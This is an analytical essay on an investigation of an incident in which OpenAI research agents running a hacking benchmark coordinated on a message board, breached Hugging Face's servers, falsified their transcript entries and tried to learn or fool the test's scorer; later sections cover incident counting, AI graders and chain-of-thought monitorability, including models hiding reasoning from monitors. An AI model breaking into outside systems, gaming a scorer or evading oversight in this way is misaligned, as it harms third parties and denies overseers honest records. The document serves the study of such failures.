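For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It had found them with a much simpler search, for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's location. This brought the total to about 1,300.

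Once Wijk and colleagues had identified who had written and read most of the messages, they could sort them by project and work out how each project had developed. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had previously taken for a stage in one of these projects, was part of an agent's name. That agent was one of the main organisers and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In about 7% of the transcripts, they found that agents had falsified entries, which an earlier scan for deception had missed.

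Some of the published findings still rest on smaller samples. For example, the investigators scanned only 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended. They found strong evidence that agents often did. A sample of that size can establish this, but it can't give a reliable rate.

### How much the transcripts contained

To measure how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew random messages from the copy of the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. A complete set should include the agent behind every message. This test works because Artifactory stored the messages separately from the transcripts, much as Florida's election-day reports gave NORC a separate count of the ballots it should have received.

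In the final test, an AI model searched the transcripts to find who wrote each of 100 messages dated between 7 and 13 July. For 93 of them, it found the exact action that posted the message. For six more, it found a likely author but not the action, usually because part of the transcript was missing. The table compares this with the earlier checks. The last column gives standard 95% confidence intervals, which the investigators did not publish.

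| Check | Messages traced | Share | Range the sample supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 transcripts, messages about the attack | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| The same 15 messages, searched again by OpenAI | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| 285 transcripts, OpenAI's larger sample of messages about the attack | 25% of about 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| 1,300 transcripts, all kinds of messages, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
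| 1,300 transcripts, all kinds of messages, at least a likely author found | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6% to almost 100% |

The range for the 93 messages, 86% to 97%, covers the shares that are reasonably compatible with the sample. If the transcripts contained 86% of all messages, a random sample of 100 would include 93 or more traceable ones only about one time in 40. If they contained 97%, a sample would include 93 or fewer about as rarely.

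Wijk and colleagues claim to have "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board. That is a fair summary of the best estimate, but the sample alone can't rule out 87%. A separate calculation gives the claim some further support. It suggests that 3% to 4% of activity was lost because an agent's recent history disappeared from the transcript when its computing environment reset. The calculation first gave 7.5%, which the investigators thought was too high, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check the adjustment.

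They also claim that the agents in their dataset wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. The sample only just supports this, since its range starts slightly below 95%, and the claim depends on accepting all six of the likely authors. The investigators describe the match as clear for only two of the six. If one counts only those two, the result is 95 out of 100 and the range is 89% to 98%. (Their table of results adds up to 101 messages, so one entry must be wrong or counted twice, but this hardly affects the ranges.)

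Confidence intervals also assume that the search makes no mistakes. The first two rows of the table show that it can make many, because they cover the same 15 messages and the same transcripts, yet OpenAI found twice as many authors in one search as in the other. In the final test, the investigators told the model to keep trying other methods when a search failed, which should have reduced such mistakes.

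A bigger limitation is that the test counts messages, not agents. Suppose 100 agents were missing from the dataset and each had written five messages. Their 500 messages would be less than 1% of those on the board, and a random sample of 100 messages would probably include at most one of them. The dataset could therefore contain nearly all the messages while missing a fair number of agents that wrote only a few.

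The test also cannot detect agents that took part in the attack without using the main board, since both the test and OpenAI's search relied on that board. OpenAI's first selection had about 285 transcripts and the later board search found 1,196, but the combined set had only about 1,300, so roughly 180 must be in both. The board search therefore missed about 100 transcripts that OpenAI had first selected for signs of the intrusion. A few of these may come from agents that attacked Hugging Face independently. Others may come from agents that mentioned the company only in passing or ran outside the chosen dates.

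Agents also communicated elsewhere, for example by leaving files on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through Artifactory. The investigators found this plausible but did not examine it closely. They also think agents probably had not altered the board, because every attempt they saw to edit or delete a message failed. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to change it.

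### Dates, questions and redactions

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were, and whether agents had behaved like this before.

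These limits left out several events that matter for judging OpenAI. According to the company's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May. After the security alert of 27 June, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the old messages, and resumed testing two days later. The company says the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Wijk and colleagues could not test that explanation, so their report covers what agents did after testing resumed but not whether OpenAI should have resumed it.

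The end date had a similar effect. OpenAI chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. On 19 July agents took control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers, and an alert that day led the company to discover what had been going on. The investigators received no transcripts from that part of the incident.

OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It removed details of how the research model was trained, how long the transcripts were and how often environments reset. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they mark.

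The private version of the investigators' report quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. Readers can check at least one of these paraphrases, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published on the same day, appears to quote the original. An agent was considering whether to research a bug for another agent. In the paraphrase, the agent thinks its help might free up other agents' time to find a generally useful approach. The original reads, "Yet collective may yield generic route if someone frees time." The two are close, but in the original it is unclear whose time would be freed. Small shifts like this are hard to avoid when turning terse, ambiguous notes into full sentences.

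### Missing times and missing endings

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these by finding moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the computer's date, and spacing the other steps evenly in between.

Suppose an agent saw that it was 10:00 at its 100th step and 11:00 at its 160th. The method would date the 130th step to 10:30. But one command in that hour might have taken 40 minutes. The true time would then be about 10:10 if that command came after the 130th step, or about 10:50 if it came before.

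The investigators tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the others. Over about 139,000 trials, half of the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These trials overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to be close together and some stretches have hardly any. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough to establish that the attack grew rapidly on 11 July, but not always enough to tell which of two agents made a discovery first.

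Some transcripts also seem to end too early. In one case, a program that an agent had started was still posting messages more than three hours after the last message in the agent's transcript. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think something external shut them down, but they did not examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. They therefore don't know what answers those agents would have submitted, or whether their efforts to cheat would have worked.

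### AI models as the main readers

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). If the average was only two million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain about two billion words, which would take one person around 65 years to read full time.

The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. These agents searched the transcripts, sorted the messages and wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

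Wijk and colleagues caught several serious mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that they missed other errors, and they think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the ones they found.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it a harmless diagnostic. The analysis agent that described this did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents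 on the message board had approved the change.

As with the Florida reviewers, a second reader can't correct a tendency it shares with the first. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them, although they saw no specific sign that it had. Having another company's model read some of the transcripts would have given them a more independent check, but it would have exposed OpenAI's confidential data to that model.

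The model's mistakes matter more for claims about how often something happened than for claims that it happened at all. A person can confirm that a message exists, or that an agent ran a particular command, by reading the passage. But a claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends on the model not having missed such cases. Totals also depend on how the investigators worded their instructions to the model, and some estimates changed a lot when they changed the definition.

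### How the accounts compare

OpenAI's technical report gives exact times for the main events, so readers can check some of the reconstructed times against it. All times in the table are in UTC.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main message board begins | 8 July, about 23:00 | 8 July, 16:01 |
| Agent posts working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
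| Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| Agents first run commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

Three of the four times agree to within a few minutes. The seven-hour difference over the message board probably arises because the two accounts define its start differently. Wijk and colleagues date the board from the first message meant for other agents, but mention that its author had discovered how to create entries seven hours earlier. That would have been at about 16:00, so OpenAI seems to have dated the board from a test entry.

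The accounts agree less on quantities. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found two working credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. Both reports quote the agent's reasoning, but its phrase "multiple accounts" fits either number.

OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues also give different figures for how many ExploitGym tasks were impossible. This matters because agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the 898 tasks (about 270 to 360) cannot be solved with the specified flaw. OpenAI reports that its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22%. If the creators are right, models must have found the flag for some "impossible" tasks in another way, which is quite possible because OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was right.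 Both figures support the same explanation of the incident, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The accounts seem to conflict about the falsified entries. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be right if the graders and monitors see a different record, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues say that they do. All the alterations the investigators found were small and obvious tests, so they probably did not change the account of the attack, but more skilful alterations would have been harder to detect.

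Hugging Face's evidence is the most independent of OpenAI, because Hugging Face gathered much of it before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. It reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said the assessment was unfinished. OpenAI's later report describes a larger breach, in which agents ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

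On 27 July Hugging Face published a detailed timeline. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives its daily totals for the roughly 17,600 actions the company recovered: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues also found that messages on the board peaked on 11 July. Since one count comes from Hugging Face and the other from Artifactory, this is good evidence that the transcripts correctly show how the attack rose and fell over time.

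Many of the 3,779 actions recorded on 9 July were preparations elsewhere, not attacks on Hugging Face itself. Agents did not find the Hugging Face credentials until the next day. The security company HiddenLayer explains that the earlier actions appear because Hugging Face used agent logs recovered from an outside computer as well as its own records. Agents had taken over that computer, which a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting, on 9 July and later used it as a base for the attack.

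The three accounts are not fully independent. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the intrusion from the two companies' timelines, and OpenAI's report drew partly on their findings. The companies had also compared evidence on 20 July, when they established that they were investigating the same incident. Where the accounts agree on the technical steps, one may have relied on another. The investigators' findings about how agents organised themselves have less outside support, because Hugging Face never had the agents' full transcripts. Looking for a random sample of the 17,600 actions in OpenAI's transcripts would be a useful further check. Unlike the message test, it could reveal attackers that never used the board.

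### Criticism of the access terms

OpenAI arguably had too much control over an inquiry into its own conduct. The company chose the period, selected the data and decided what the public could read. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly, and they could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

They also had a reason to avoid upsetting the company, because METR depends on AI developers agreeing to give it access. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers after future incidents. They acknowledge that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but do not say which ones.

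They say they stand by their substantive claims despite these pressures. They took no payment apart from the computing credit, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. They add that OpenAI answered their questions openly, gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and brought them in while its own investigation was under way. They think this sets an excellent precedent for outside investigations of such incidents.

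This is a fairly good defence of what the report does say. The investigators disclosed its limits in detail, including some that embarrass them, and OpenAI's own replication showed that the earlier dataset was badly incomplete. OpenAI could have withheld that result and let the investigators publish without it.

The reply is less convincing about what the report leaves out. Even honest investigators can't correct for questions they agreed not to ask, and readers can't tell how the unnamed judgement calls affected the wording. The quality of the evidence also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The original agreement was for two days, and OpenAI had already accepted the investigators' offer to publish using the 285 transcripts when it decided to share the rest.

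## How definitions and reviewers change counts of AI misbehaviour

Wijk and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of the agents in their data were interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Some of their earlier estimates were around 50%.

Many of these agents had already worked out their flag by a forbidden shortcut. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found it, so they looked for ways to fake or remove the evidence. To count these agents, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and it found 20%. The model seems to have applied the definition narrowly, and the investigators expect this figure is too low. The earlier estimates of around 50% used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Among 1,300 agents, 20% is about 260 and 50% is about 650. The definition may not explain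 the whole gap, because the earlier estimates may also have used fewer transcripts.

Both figures describe interest, not action. The investigators found clear evidence of falsified entries in only 96 transcripts, or about 7%.

A count of agents interested in tampering also depends on how much the agents write down. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's chain of thought can reveal about potential misbehaviour. If a new model writes less about its plans, fewer transcripts will show an interest in tampering, even if the model tampers just as often.

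### Which transcripts to include

The 700 or so agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were about 58% of those that used the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total, and if the total was 20,000, 3.5% of them joined.

The 90% figure is the best of these for predicting what similar agents would do if they found such a board again. The 3.5% figure is weak evidence of the agents' willingness to attack, since most of them probably never saw the board. The count of 700 is also fairly generous, because it includes agents that took part only briefly, and the search counted preparations such as looking online for exposed Hugging Face credentials.

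An invented example shows how the count depends on both the definition and the set of transcripts. Suppose a company tells its coding agents never to switch off a failing test. It keeps transcripts of 1,000 sessions, and an automatic monitor flags 100 of them as unusual. A reader who made no mistakes would find 12 sessions in which an agent switched off a test, 9 of them flagged. In another 28 sessions, 15 of them flagged, an agent seriously considered doing so but didn't.

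| Definition of misbehaviour | All 1,000 sessions | The 100 flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent switched off a test | 12 (1.2%) | 9 (9%) |
| The agent switched off a test or seriously considered it | 40 (4%) | 24 (24%) |

The highest rate, 24%, is 20 times the lowest, 1.2%, although the agents' behaviour is the same throughout and nobody has made a mistake. A company that wanted to look safe could publish the lowest rate while a critic published the highest.

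### What counts as one incident

Incident totals also depend on where reviewers decide one incident ends and the next begins. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's agents compromised credentials on Hugging Face and four other platforms. A reviewer could count this as one incident, five affected platforms or 700 misbehaving agents.

Three totals from 2026 each use a different unit. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which METR began for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, lists 44 incidents. OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by 16 October (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026).

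| Total | What one unit is | Who chose the cases | What the total leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 in METR's catalogue | An episode in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions | METR | Most of the cheating in METR's own tests, and any tests designed to provoke misbehaviour |
| 19 on OpenAI's page | An episode that OpenAI wrote up | OpenAI | Episodes that OpenAI has not found or has not published |
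| More than 100 warnings | An organisation that OpenAI contacted | OpenAI | Misbehaviour that affected no outside organisation |

One episode can affect dozens of organisations, and others affect none. These totals therefore don't show that OpenAI's agents caused 19 of METR's 44 incidents, or that OpenAI hid more than 80 incidents from its page.

METR's total depends heavily on which incidents it chose to include. It found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, but included only the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 incidents came from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously. If METR had included all the solutions it judged to be cheating, the catalogue would have at least 126 entries.

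Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. METR included every incident it found described in enough detail, so a company that publishes more will have more entries even if its agents don't misbehave more often.

The selection also affects how serious the incidents look. METR reports that none of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence, and that routine monitoring could therefore have caught all of them. But an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR accepts that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

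OpenAI's total depends on when the company finds and publishes each case. It issued the first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The four cases it added in mid-October had all happened in June, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September. A monthly chart drawn in July would therefore have undercounted June's incidents.

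Before it had a framework, OpenAI sometimes left out incidents that resembled earlier ones. It said it had not disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A list compiled this way counts kinds of misbehaviour rather than incidents, so it doesn't show how common each kind is. Leaving out similar incidents is still a reasonable way to choose examples for researchers, who may learn little from a tenth case of the same problem.

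The definitions differ too. METR asks whether an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Forlini describes the incidents on OpenAI's page as misalignment, in which a model fails to follow instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. An agent that breaks into a website at its user's request goes against its developer but not its user. An agent that misunderstands an instruction could fit Forlini's description but not METR's, because it has not deliberately defied anyone.

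Public databases usually classify cases by harm instead. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that sorts AI news into incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, in which harm was plausible. METR's catalogue would include an agent that cheats in a METR test and harms nobody, but this would not be an OECD incident. Fraud committed with an AI that works as intended could be an OECD incident but would not belong in METR's catalogue.

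A story can count as an incident or a hazard depending on how a journalist wrote it. The OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) groups several articles about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The OECD's monitor labels one article an incident because the article describes "actual incidents of harm". Its explanation for TechCrunch's article in the same group is that such attacks "could plausibly lead to harm", which is the test for a hazard.

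*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm, a definition that would include both articles' events. It also identifies seven ways reporting systems differ, including who submits reports, whether anyone enforces reporting and whether reporters can stay anonymous. Two systems with identical definitions could still produce very different totals if only one of them penalised companies for not reporting incidents.

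### How reviewers' mistakes affect a count

Even when the definition and the set of transcripts are fixed, a reviewer has to decide which transcripts meet the definition. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches, each for a different behaviour. For each stretch of transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions.

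One search looked for agents that had tried to alert humans to the attack or other misconduct, or had at least considered it. It returned ten hits, but the investigators think only three to six were real. None of those agents alerted anyone. One noticed exposed credentials and wondered whether to report them, but decided that this wasn't its task. Another saw no user it could notify.

The range of three to six suggests that some cases were hard to classify even after a closer look. It is unclear whether a passing thought about reporting something counts as considering it. Still, how these cases are classified hardly affects the main finding, because even all ten hits would be less than 1% of the transcripts.

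Cases the model missed could matter more, and checking its hits can't reveal them. The search for falsified transcript entries missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. If the search for agents that considered alerting humans also missed ten transcripts, investigators who read 100 of the 1,300 at random would have about a 45% chance of finding none of them. At two million tokens per transcript, reading those 100 would take one person about five years. Planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the model finds would be quicker, though planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones.

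False alarms and missed cases can raise or lower a measured rate. Suppose the company in the earlier example uses a model that finds two-thirds of the sessions in which an agent switched off a test, but wrongly counts 1% of the other sessions. Across all 1,000 sessions, it finds 8 of the 12 real cases and adds about 10 false ones, so the measured rate is 1.8% instead of the true 1.2%. Among the 100 flagged sessions, it finds 6 of the 9 real cases and adds about one false one, so the measured rate is 7% instead of 9%. When misbehaviour is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can add more false cases than the model finds real ones.

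Rarity also makes agreement between reviewers look better than it is, as blank positions did on Florida's ballots. If two people each flag ten of the 1,300 transcripts but have none in common, they still agree on 98.5% of them. A common remedy is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two people who each flagged ten transcripts at random would also agree on about 98.5% of the full set, so kappa in this example is roughly zero.

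Reviewers can also agree on what an agent wrote but disagree about what it meant. One agent in the Hugging Face incident considered a different way of loading some code because it would look less suspicious. Wijk and colleagues list this among the strongest known examples of an agent trying to avoid detection by humans. An AI agent that helped with the analysis thought the example was not very concerning, because the first agent was dealing with software that rejects malicious-looking web addresses. If that interpretation is right, the case should be counted as an attempt to evade automatic checks instead.

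Two of the incidents on OpenAI's page involve unreliable AI graders. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Forlini reports that the model grading the agent's work did not consistently treat this as a problem. In the other, on 6 October 2026, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation. METR also used a model, Claude Opus 4.7, to help score the severity of its 44 incidents, seven of which involved Opus 4.7 itself. The scores do not affect METR's total, but a different model or a panel of people would have been more independent.

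The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that when a scoring program misses cheating during training, it rewards the cheating and makes further cheating more likely.

### Which agent was responsible

When several AI agents work together, a reviewer may also have to decide which of them caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well language models do this. Their dataset, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Each log has a label for the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. The researchers tried three automatic methods of finding both.

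The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Even OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which were among the strongest reasoning models when the study began, were too inaccurate to be useful in practice.

Those models are now far out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages in the Hugging Face inquiry's final test of completeness. That task was easier in one respect than finding a decisive error, because a message has a definite author and wording the model can search for. A decisive error may look like any other step until someone works out what would have happened without it.

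The result also depends on how "decisive" is defined. Suppose a research agent copies a figure for the wrong year at step 4, and an editing agent whose job is to check the figures approves it at step 9. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure. The research agent is at fault if the decisive error is the earliest such step, and the editing agent is at fault if it is the last missed chance to fix the mistake. A model that always named the editing agent would score 0% on this log under the first definition and 100% under the second.

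It is even harder to say which agent caused the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that had founded the message board asked the others about Hugging Face credentials, a second agent found some and later made a server disclose data, and a third ran the first commands on the company's servers. Hundreds of others helped, and reviewers could reasonably call any of these three the cause, depending on the rule they used.

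## Inferring an AI system's motives from transcripts and re-runs

Investigators can agree on all the commands an agent ran and still disagree about why it ran them. The reason an agent writes down may not be what caused its behaviour.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent chooses a supplier called Alpha and writes that Alpha is the cheapest. The company then repeats the request 200 times, listing Alpha first in 100 runs and second in the other 100. The agent chooses Alpha 80 times when it is listed first and 35 times when it is listed second, and always gives price as its reason. The order of the list clearly affects the choice, but nobody could learn this from the transcript of a single purchase.

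Here, a motive is a goal that guides what a system does. If the system stopped believing that an action served the goal, it would be less likely to take that action. This definition does not require the system to have feelings.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack in a post on 21 July 2026. It described its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had correctly guessed that Hugging Face held the solutions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that they had gone to "extreme lengths" to get them. Both articles relied on OpenAI's post, so they don't independently confirm it.

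Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. Their best argument is that the agents already had a way to get the answers. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent had posted a likely method for calculating the flag for any task. Another agent later extracted its real flag and found that it matched the method's result. The agents thought they still needed a way past the scorer's check on how they had found the flag. The scorer's code might have helped them with that, but a stolen answer key would not have.

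The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the peak hour for joining. The model labelled every reason it found, so one agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
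| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of these agents must have expressed both of the top two reasons. When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another agent's transcript because it contained a solution, or because it showed how the scorer had responded. If the model had wrongly put 15 agents in the first group instead of the second, the two groups would really be equal in size.

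The sample also provides little evidence about the agents that started the attack. The agent that founded the message board had asked the others for Hugging Face credentials. It wanted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find hidden logs of earlier attempts at its own task. It reasoned, "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration." That sounds more like looking for help with the task than studying the scorer.

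A third agent, one of the main organisers on the board, hoped instead that Hugging Face's network also ran the programs the agents were supposed to attack, which would let them substitute easier versions. It seemed to lose interest when others found no sign of this. Losing interest then would be good evidence of its motive, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

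In its August technical report, OpenAI still says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The report also lists what they took, including a private 16 MB CyberGym archive and a private 731 MB CyberGym file. But an agent interested in the scorer might have wanted these files too. It would be more informative to check whether the agents then searched the files for working attacks or for signs of how the scorer behaved.

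The evidence favours Wijk and colleagues' reading for most of the agents that joined the attack, but it is less clear for those that led it. OpenAI's account is too narrow, though not wrong, since OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that agents tried to hide from the scorer how they had found their flags. The difference affects how to prevent another attack, because keeping answer keys out of reach would remove the temptation for agents that want answers but would not stop those that want to learn how to fool a scorer.

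### Why written reasoning is useful but incomplete

The agents spent days on elaborate schemes instead of submitting flags that OpenAI's test would have accepted. This would be baffling without their chain of thought, which shows that they expected a stricter check.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons why this text can be revealing. First, developers usually train a reasoning model by rewarding its final answer and do not grade the reasoning directly, so the reasoning may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Second, hard tasks require long chains of steps, and current models have to write some of these down. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to. The paper accepts that this tendency is not a robust basis for monitoring, but argues that it can still expose misbehaviour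 that would otherwise go unnoticed.

The Hugging Face transcripts are fairly good evidence by this standard. Agents wrote openly about faking their records, and a search for agents planning to disguise their chain of thought found none. Many seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, and an agent that expects no reader has less reason to write a misleading explanation. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" But GPT-5.6 Sol ran the search, and it missed known examples of other behaviour.

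An agent may also need very little reasoning to decide to join an attack. It could decide in one step and then write a justification, and the transcript would look much the same as if that reasoning had led to the decision.

Written reasoning is becoming less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

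One of the institute's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without being asked. In simulations, some recent models got past monitors more often when the monitors saw only their actions.

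OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) examines where these two abilities come from. Models reasoned better without writing when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some architectural changes also helped. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions, could increase the model's control over what it wrote, as could training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, since a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so. But they expect monitoring through the chain of thought to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

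If an agent writes a detailed plan to deceive a scorer and then carries it out, the plan is still strong evidence of what the agent was trying to do. But if the transcript contains no such plan, investigators can conclude less from its absence for GPT-6 Astra than for an older model.

Asking the model afterwards doesn't reliably establish its motives. When AISI asked models whether they had cheated in tests, even those that admitted the actions often described them as allowed. This may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview each called such behaviour acceptable in one answer and unacceptable in another.

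Even an honest chain of thought would leave out some causes of a model's behavior, because the model may not know how its training shaped it. In one training task described in OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no control for setting it. The agent took over the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main Hugging Face model. OpenAI had also trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

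An agent that wrote about helping its peers may have had that motive, and training may explain why. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but an increase during training does not show which rewards caused it. To find out, the company would have to train a similar model without the suspected rewards and compare the two.

### Changing one feature and running it again

A re-run puts the model back in the same situation with one feature changed. If the change affects how often the behaviour occurs across many runs, the feature influences the behaviour, whether or not that feature appears in the model's output.

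One Hugging Face agent admitted that attacking outside systems was beyond the task's scope, but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Investigators could test these two reasons separately by giving some agents a solvable task and changing nothing else, then restoring the impossible task and removing the other agents' messages.

Investigators could also test the disputed motive by giving some agents the scorer's code at the start. If the original agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, far fewer of the agents given the code should attack it. Giving agents an answer key instead should make little difference, because they could already calculate the flags.

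These tests are only possible if enough of the original situation survives.

| What must survive | Why it matters | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Another version may behave differently | OpenAI locked away the main model |
| The instructions | A few words can change what the model does | They told agents to use only the specified vulnerability |
| The tools | An agent can't repeat an action without the means to do it | OpenAI later removed Artifactory from the research system |
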